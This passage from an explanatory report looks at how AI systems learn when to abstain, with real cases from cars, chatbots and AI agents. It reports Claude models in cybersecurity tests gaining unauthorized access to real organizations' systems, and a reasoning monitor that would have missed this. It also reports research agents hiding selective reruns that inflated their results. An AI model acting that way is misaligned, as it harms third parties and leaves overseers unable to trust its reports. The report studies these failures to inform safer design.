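| Names of restorers | 10% | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 | −21.50 |
| Answering pays above | | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |

The assistant should answer three kinds of question when the penalty is 1, two when it is 3, and one when it is 9. When the penalty is 24, the assistant should decline every question, because the museum is then requiring 96% reliability and the model reaches at most 95%.

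### How training can end in silence

A model can also learn to decline everything even when some questions are worth answering. With a penalty of 3, the ideal assistant earns 0.2 per question, while one that answers everything loses 0.72. Early in training, the assistant may not distinguish the five kinds of question well, so it can raise its reward by declining more of every kind. But then it produces few answers to learn from. If it answers only 1% of the time, a group of eight responses contains no answers in about 92% of cases. All eight responses then earn zero, leaving no difference in reward to learn from. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can cause this kind of early, irreversible collapse.

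Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the collapse occurs if answering everything loses reward on average and the questions share parts of the model, so that pressure to decline hard ones spreads to easy ones. If the model answers with probability $a$, the training signal from the reward is proportional to $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at $a = 50\%$ but only about 0.01 at $a = 1\%$.

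Developers usually penalize the model for drifting from its original version, which should pull it back towards answering. But that pull is scaled by the same factor, so it fades too. The average reward still climbs towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. In an experiment, Che and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model soon stopped answering questions it could still solve.

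GRPO, a popular training method, can also cancel the effect of the chosen penalty size, because it rescales rewards by their spread within each group of responses. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and the other is wrong. The wrong answer's rescaled reward is −2.65 whether the penalty is 3 or 9, and a right answer in its place would get +2.65. Errors and right answers then count equally, so the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%.

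To prevent collapse, some researchers adjust the reward for declining to answer. In *TIAR* (2026), this reward is 1 when all of the model's attempts at a question fail, −1 when all succeed, and in between otherwise. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward for declining that is based on how often an earlier version of the model got the question right, and adjusts that reward during training.

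*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* replaces the average reward with a different objective. Its scheme gives 1 for success, $c$ for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error. With ordinary training on a maze that had an easily reached safe square, a small network almost never used the square at $c = 0.1$ and always did at 0.3 or above. The new method instead maximizes

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E),$$

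where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success and error. Doubling the success rate from 1% to 2% raises $\log p_S$ as much as doubling it from 50% to 100%, so the pressure to solve problems doesn't fade when success is rare.

If the model's answers to a question are right with probability $p$ below the threshold $c$, the new objective is highest when the model answers with probability $(1-c)/(1-p)$ rather than always abstaining. With $c = 0.8$ and $p = 0.4$, it would still answer a third of the time.

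The researchers trained a single 4-billion-parameter model to follow several levels of caution stated in the prompt. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it answered 79.1% of problems incorrectly at the most optimistic setting and 8.9% at the most cautious, while the share it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If it answered every problem at the optimistic setting, it solved about 21% there and about 18% at the cautious setting, so about a third of its cautious answers were wrong. At a threshold of 0.8, at most a fifth should be wrong.

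In Minesweeper, avoiding mines without finishing the game counted as a fallback. With $c = 0.5$, success rose from 67.4% to 77.4% and errors fell from 17.0% to 6.0%. The researchers suspect that learning to play safely led the model to positions from which it could finish more easily.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Training can also reward accurate confidence and leave the decision to abstain until later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence $q$ with each answer. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

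$$y-(q-y)^2.$$

The squared term comes from the Brier score. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the model does best by stating confidence $p$, which gives an average reward of $p^2$. This reward increases with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Replacing the squared gap with a logarithmic score can give the model a higher reward for a deliberately wrong answer than for its best attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right then earns at most about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0.

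Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions, sometimes removing the passages needed to answer them. The model's accuracy was 62.1% and its expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for a copy rewarded only for right answers. The improvement carried over to six other question sets, where the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46, but 0.21 is still large. Answers given at 80% confidence might be right only about 60% of the time.

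Che and colleagues recommend training a model to always answer and state its confidence, then applying a confidence cutoff after training, because such a model can't learn to stop answering during training. On mathematics problems, however, the method in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than this approach.

### Teaching models to notice flawed questions

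Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. For an unanswerable question, the reward was 0.3 for "I don't know", plus 0.7 if another model accepted the explanation. For an answerable one, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for "I don't know".

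This reward trains the model to spot flawed questions but not to recognize its own limits, because guessing always earns a higher reward than declining when a question is answerable but too hard for the model.

The penalty for declining answerable questions raises the probability of a flaw at which the model should decline. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving a question if it is answerable, and can explain the flaw if it is not. It should then decline if the chance of a flaw exceeds 60%, or 33% without the penalty. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty, the model declined 36.2% of answerable questions, up from 20.4%, and its accuracy on them fell from 57.2% to 46.1%.

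Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, changed when models abstain by training them on a single question. It asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call and gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the initial rate. Training moved each model's word probabilities closer to those of a "teacher", a frozen copy of the same model with an added instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. The model being trained received only the question and generated 32 responses at each of ten steps. The training used no correct answer or label.

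The table compares both methods with simpler alternatives. The first four rows and the last four come from different tests.

| Model and method | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
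| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 47.0% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, abstention instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, same method with 1,120 questions | 76.7% | 0.9% | 90.0% |
| AbstentionOPSD, one question | 86.1% | 3.2% | 87.1% |

Abstain-R1 answered more questions correctly than the original model, but training without unanswerable questions gave about ten percentage points more correct answers than Abstain-R1, so learning to abstain reduced accuracy. Putting five examples in the prompt also produced much of the improvement in abstention. The single payphone question lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on answerable questions by 3.5 points.

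### Better recognition or more reluctance?

A model that declines more questions after training may have become better at recognizing the ones it would get wrong, or merely more reluctant to answer. To tell these apart, a researcher can take the original model and withhold its least confident answers until it answers the same share of questions as the trained one. If the two models' error rates on the questions they answer match, training has only moved the model along its old risk–coverage curve, whereas a lower error rate for the trained model means that training has improved the curve.

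Even a better curve need not show better recognition, because training may also have improved the answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two effects. Suppose a model originally gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 30 questions, 24 of which it would originally have got wrong. Among the other 70, it corrects five more answers than it spoils. The selective risk is then

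$$\frac{40-24-5}{70}\approx 16\%.$$

The 24 measures recognition and the 5 measures better answers. Declining 30 questions at random would have removed only about 12 errors.

The same analysis was applied to TruthRL, a method that uses rewards of 1, 0 and −1, on nine combinations of models and factual question sets. On average, 84.3% of the questions the trained models declined were ones they had got wrong before training. The figure was 84.6% when the original models' answers were instead withheld based on semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between repeated answers. The trained models outperformed this approach only because they answered better.

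Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At the same coverage, their method had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. So on factual questions, training to abstain seems to add little to the recognition that existing signals provide. Such training can still reduce computation, since semantic entropy requires several answers to each question. The result may not hold for flawed questions, where semantic entropy did little better than chance in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

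AbstentionOPSD is a clearer case of training changing a model's decision to answer, because the model's internal signal of answerability was already good and barely changed. A probe fitted to the original Qwen3-4B separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 95.7%, and the same probe scored 95.5% after training. Before training, while reasoning, the model identified the flaw in nearly four in five unanswerable questions, but still gave an unsupported answer to 42.7% of those. After training, that share fell to 4.5%.

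The effect is more selective than a general reluctance to answer. When Li and Gu trained on the payphone question with its missing sentence restored, abstention on unanswerable questions stayed at 45.8%. Training on the flawed version also nearly tripled abstention on unanswerable graduate-level science questions, to 72.5%. Those questions covered new subjects, but they were still unanswerable because information was missing. The method also depends on a model that already responds to the instruction to abstain, and with the smallest model, the instruction alone worked better than the training.

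Abstain-R1's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by 59 percentage points on a test drawn largely from the same sources as its training examples, but by only 10 and 9 points on two tests it had not trained on. On the test with the 10-point rise, it declined 40.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 30.0%, and 16.8% of answerable ones, up from 15.3%. The larger increase on unanswerable questions shows that the model had not just become more reluctant to answer in general, but it still answered most of them.

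The mathematics model in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* also abstained on other subjects. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 to 0.68 on AbstentionBench as it was prompted to be more cautious. However, a model can also get a high F1 score by declining too often. If half of the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines everything scores 0.67.

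### Declining within a team of agents

In some commercial systems, a coordinator model passes requests to smaller, specialized models called sub-agents. If a sub-agent guesses, the coordinator may present the guess to the user as fact. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in an assistant for online merchants.

One merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50 years old. The sub-agent had no filters for gender or age, so it searched for customers tagged "male" and "30-50 years old". The assistant then told the merchant that there were no such customers, although it lacked the data to tell. The airport's false "no" about Aberdeen was the same kind of error.

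A bare "I don't know" would have prevented the false answer but given the coordinator little to act on. The researchers therefore trained sub-agents to give one of four reasons for declining, along with a short explanation:

| Reason | What the coordinator can do |
|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous | Ask what the user means |
| Necessary information is missing | Ask for it |
| The sub-agent lacks the capability | Explain the limit and suggest an alternative |
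| The request belongs elsewhere | Send it to another sub-agent |

After training, the sub-agent reported that the gender and age filters were unavailable, and the assistant offered to select customers by purchases or location instead.

The training set contained about 13,900 requests, including 1,086 that the sub-agent should decline. Training raised the share of correct sub-agent responses from 68.5% to 78.9%, while describing the four reasons in the prompt without training raised it only to 70.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from the sub-agent that selected customers, where about 24% of requests called for abstention. The share of correct responses barely changed for the sub-agent that analysed sales data, where fewer than 2% of requests called for abstention.

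Human experts also judged 2,000 real requests from June 2026. They rated 84% of the new system's responses successful, compared with 71.5% for the existing one. When sub-agents declined a request, they were right 93% of the time, but they declined only 70% of the requests they should have.

### The cost in usefulness

A model that declines more often may be less useful, and the loss can be substantial where few questions are flawed. Suppose 200 of 10,000 questions are unanswerable, and Qwen3-4B performs as it did in Li and Gu's test. Training on the payphone question would make it decline about 78 more of the unanswerable questions but give about 343 fewer right answers to the others. This is worthwhile only if answering an unanswerable question does more than four times as much harm as losing a right answer.

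That ratio is higher for a pharmacist than for a quiz writer. Developers can still serve both with one model if they keep the threshold adjustable, either with a sentence in the prompt or with a cutoff applied after the model answers.

Training a model to abstain can remove the ability to adjust how often it answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that TruthRL's coverage barely changed when they retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining. An adjustable cutoff still requires a confidence signal that separates right answers from wrong ones.

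## Cases from systems in use

Researchers chose the questions in the tests above and knew how to mark the answers. A system in use receives inputs that nobody chose in advance, and its errors become public mainly through crash investigations, court rulings and companies' reviews of their own logs. These cases can show that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory, how it unfolds and what harm it does. They can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many similar errors went unnoticed.

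Errors that leave records are more likely to become well-documented cases, so a collection of cases probably overstates how often a system had some warning that it was outside its competence.

### A written boundary for driverless cars

A driverless car's operational design domain is a written list of the conditions in which it may drive itself, such as the roads, weather and speeds. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, told the US Senate's commerce committee that the domain may also depend on whether a human occupant is available. Within the domain, the system is responsible for avoiding hazards.

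Suppose a town licenses a driverless shuttle to run on six streets, at up to 40 km/h and never in snow. The shuttle can monitor all three limits by comparing its satellite position with a map, reading its speed and checking its cameras for snow. If it starts to snow, the shuttle pulls over or hands control to a person, which is a form of abstention.

Using the list also means assuming that the software can cope with anything it meets within those limits. This is a boundary assumption, like the completeness statement about flights from Bergen, and no sensor measures whether it is true. If a carnival procession turns into one of the six streets, the shuttle is still on a permitted road, in permitted weather and at a permitted speed, even if the software can't handle the procession.

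### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, and she was not at a marked crossing. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

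The self-driving Uber SUV's radar detected the pedestrian about 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019), and the software first classified her as a vehicle. It then switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Streetsblog (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and that the system could not correctly predict her path while her classification kept changing. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely.

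A car travelling at 60 km/h covers about 73 metres in the 4.4 seconds between those two moments, and it can brake to a stop on a dry road in about 20 metres. The sensors therefore detected her in time, but the system wrongly assumed that people on foot cross only at crossings.

The car's list of classes, unlike the recycling plant's, included one for unknown objects. But an "unknown" label prevents a crash only if it makes the car respond cautiously, for example by slowing down. Monitoring whether the car was within its operational design domain would probably not have helped either, since a dry, lit city street is an ordinary place to test a car.

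The changing classifications were a warning. Semantic entropy uses conflicts among a language model's answers as a sign that the model may be wrong, and a designer could similarly have made the car brake whenever its classifications of a nearby object conflicted. The remaining safeguard was the human operator, but the Tempe police found that she had been watching a television show.

### Waymo's cars in a freeway closure

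In November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Separately, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. The ban covers passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

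Waymo's cars could drive on freeways, and a map of permitted roads doesn't change when a crew sets out cones, so the cars had to recognize the closure from sensor data. All three cars failed at the same place, which suggests that cars running the same software can't serve as independent checks on each other.

Waymo cars had already driven into construction zones in May, after which the company took corrective action and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles. The DMV cited these "recurring incursions" as the reason for the ban. Its order replaced a boundary that the cars had failed to detect with one that they can check on a map, but the cars must now also avoid the many freeway journeys with no construction on the route. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, and that safety problems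 had now led it to halt them in California twice in 2026.

Waymo said the Burlingame incident involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), so it would not appear in a count of injury crashes. Such counts also average over all driving, so a car could have a good overall record and still be dangerous to road workers.

### Told that the internet was a simulation

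Four Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes the first three incidents, which the company regarded mainly as operational failures. In their written reasoning, the models kept calling their surroundings simulated, and Anthropic took this as evidence that they believed it.

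Anthropic revised that explanation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its researchers showed fresh copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, the outputs that the model had received during its test, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original session, the model had clearly recognized such signs in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. It had treated 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question in the other 27%.

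This gap arises partly because the researchers asked the copies a direct question, while the original model had to raise it unprompted. But the model did address the question in nearly three quarters of its actions, and it almost always chose "simulated". At one point, it noted that a website's bot protection seemed like that of the real internet, but one step later it was again fairly confident that it was in a simulation.

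If a model treats every sign that it is on the real internet as part of a perfect copy, more evidence can't reveal its mistake, so it has to consider what would happen if it is wrong. When the researchers interrupted a replay to ask Mythos 5 whether its target was real, it put the chance at 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2%. Even a 5% chance is reason enough to stop if harming a real organization is more than 20 times as bad as abandoning a test.

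Recognizing the evidence did not reliably change the model's actions either. The researchers replayed the session from just before the model committed to its plan and added stronger signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from going ahead in every replay. Similarly, some of the smaller models in earlier experiments answered questions even when their activations indicated that the questions were unanswerable.

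One of the tools used to interpret the model's activations indicated that the environment was real in 19% of the actions where the model explicitly called it simulated in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false explanations.

Another of the four models, an internal research model, did test whether its surroundings were real. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet, and reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. It later recognized the name of a real company and stopped, but in replays of that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

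Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because its website was reachable from the test network and its name matched the fictional target's. A warning evidently has to address the specific assumption that is false. Further signs that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model kept interacting with the site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition reduced it to zero.

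Two of the models might have stopped earlier if they had been able to abstain. The research model's intended target had shut down, which made its task impossible. When the researchers replayed the task with an added instruction that the model could stop without penalty if the environment had failed, it stopped every time within four steps of losing the target. The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, already had a command for giving up and tried to do so eight times, but an error in the test software kept the session running.

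A model's false premise can also mislead a separate monitor. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which are designed to block harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar severity. But very few of those sessions could have combined a hacking exercise, an open connection and a false statement about that connection, so the search doesn't show how often the failure occurs under those conditions. In a simulated re-creation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. However, the models' statements that they were in a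 simulation were true there, so the figures may not apply to real systems.

### Invented court cases

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalized two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Courts around the world have since dealt with many more such filings, most from people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

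The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits better models and tools, but part of the decline may reflect the time it takes to find cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of December 2025. Adding the 1,390 cases from 2026 gives 2,102. The other 232 in the current total are presumably decisions from before 2026 that Charlotin found later. The counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

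The database can't show how often AI tools invent cases. Charlotin notes that it tracks court decisions, not all fake citations, which are more numerous. Fabrications that neither the judge nor the opposing side notices never appear in the data, as the Canadian National Magazine points out about a similar count. The number of filings prepared with AI is also unknown. Charlotin concludes that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

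A chatbot without access to legal records can write an invented case name as fluently as a real one, and the user wrongly assumes that it has looked the case up. Citations are simple to check, and Hicks describes free tools that compare them with court records. Treating a case as invented because the records lack it is a closed-world inference, so its reliability depends on how complete the records are. A lookup also won't show whether a real case supports the argument. If better tools replace invented cases with misused ones, the count of invented cases could fall faster than the number of errors.

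### Chatbots on questions of public interest

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, chose its questions in advance instead of relying on reported errors. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

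Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, or failed to recognize that a policy or figure had changed. They treated their information as still true, as the planner in the Unix experiments would have done if someone had moved a file undetected.

Several chatbots also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Prescriptions, for example, are free in Scotland, but most working-age adults in England have to pay for them. A chatbot that doesn't know where the user lives should ask or give both answers.

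Asking the same question every day reveals inconsistency that a single test would miss. A chatbot that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday may have the correct information but use it unreliably. However, 22 questions are too few to establish an error rate for the much wider range of things people ask.

### Overstated research results

The research group Epoch AI gave two models a task that they largely failed. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Their methods were compared with a recent one that human researchers had published and neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

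Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If a method has no effect and its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' transcripts show that both recognized the repeats would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all.

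In this case, abstaining honestly would have meant reporting that the experiments had found no useful method. The models' own records contained the evidence for this, but a reader of the final reports would not have learned it. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the models were cheating intentionally, confused or just incoherent. People had to check everything, which removed much of the benefit of delegating the research.

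### Who could have acted on the evidence

| Case | Who set the boundary | Evidence that the system had crossed it | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Uber's designers, who made no allowance for pedestrians away from crossings | Conflicting classifications over several seconds | The car, by braking early; the operator, if she had been watching the road |
| Waymo, Burlingame | Waymo and the DMV, through the roads on which the cars could drive | The closure itself, and similar incidents in May | The cars, if they had recognized it; Waymo and the DMV, by restricting freeway driving earlier |
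| Claude in cybersecurity tests | The people who set up the tests, through a false statement in the instructions | Many signs of a real internet | The models; a monitor that judged actions instead of reasoning; staff watching the network |
| Court citations | Users, who assumed that the tool had looked up the cases | No matching case in court records | The person filing, before submission; the judge or opposing side, afterwards |
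| Full Fact's test | The chatbots' developers, through training data and access to current sources | Newer official information; a question that didn't specify the nation | The chatbots, by searching or asking; users who checked |
| Epoch AI's task | Epoch AI, which defined success | The models' own experimental results | The models, by reporting failure; reviewers, who did catch it |

The people closest to the system were often poorly placed to catch the error because they had accepted the same assumption. A litigant who thinks a chatbot looks up cases has no reason to look them up again. The judges, regulators and reviewers who found the errors had not relied on that assumption, but most examined the evidence only after the system had acted.

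How much that delay matters depends on the task. There is usually time for someone to check a court filing or a research report. Uber's car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her, so any check that could have saved her had to take place in the car.
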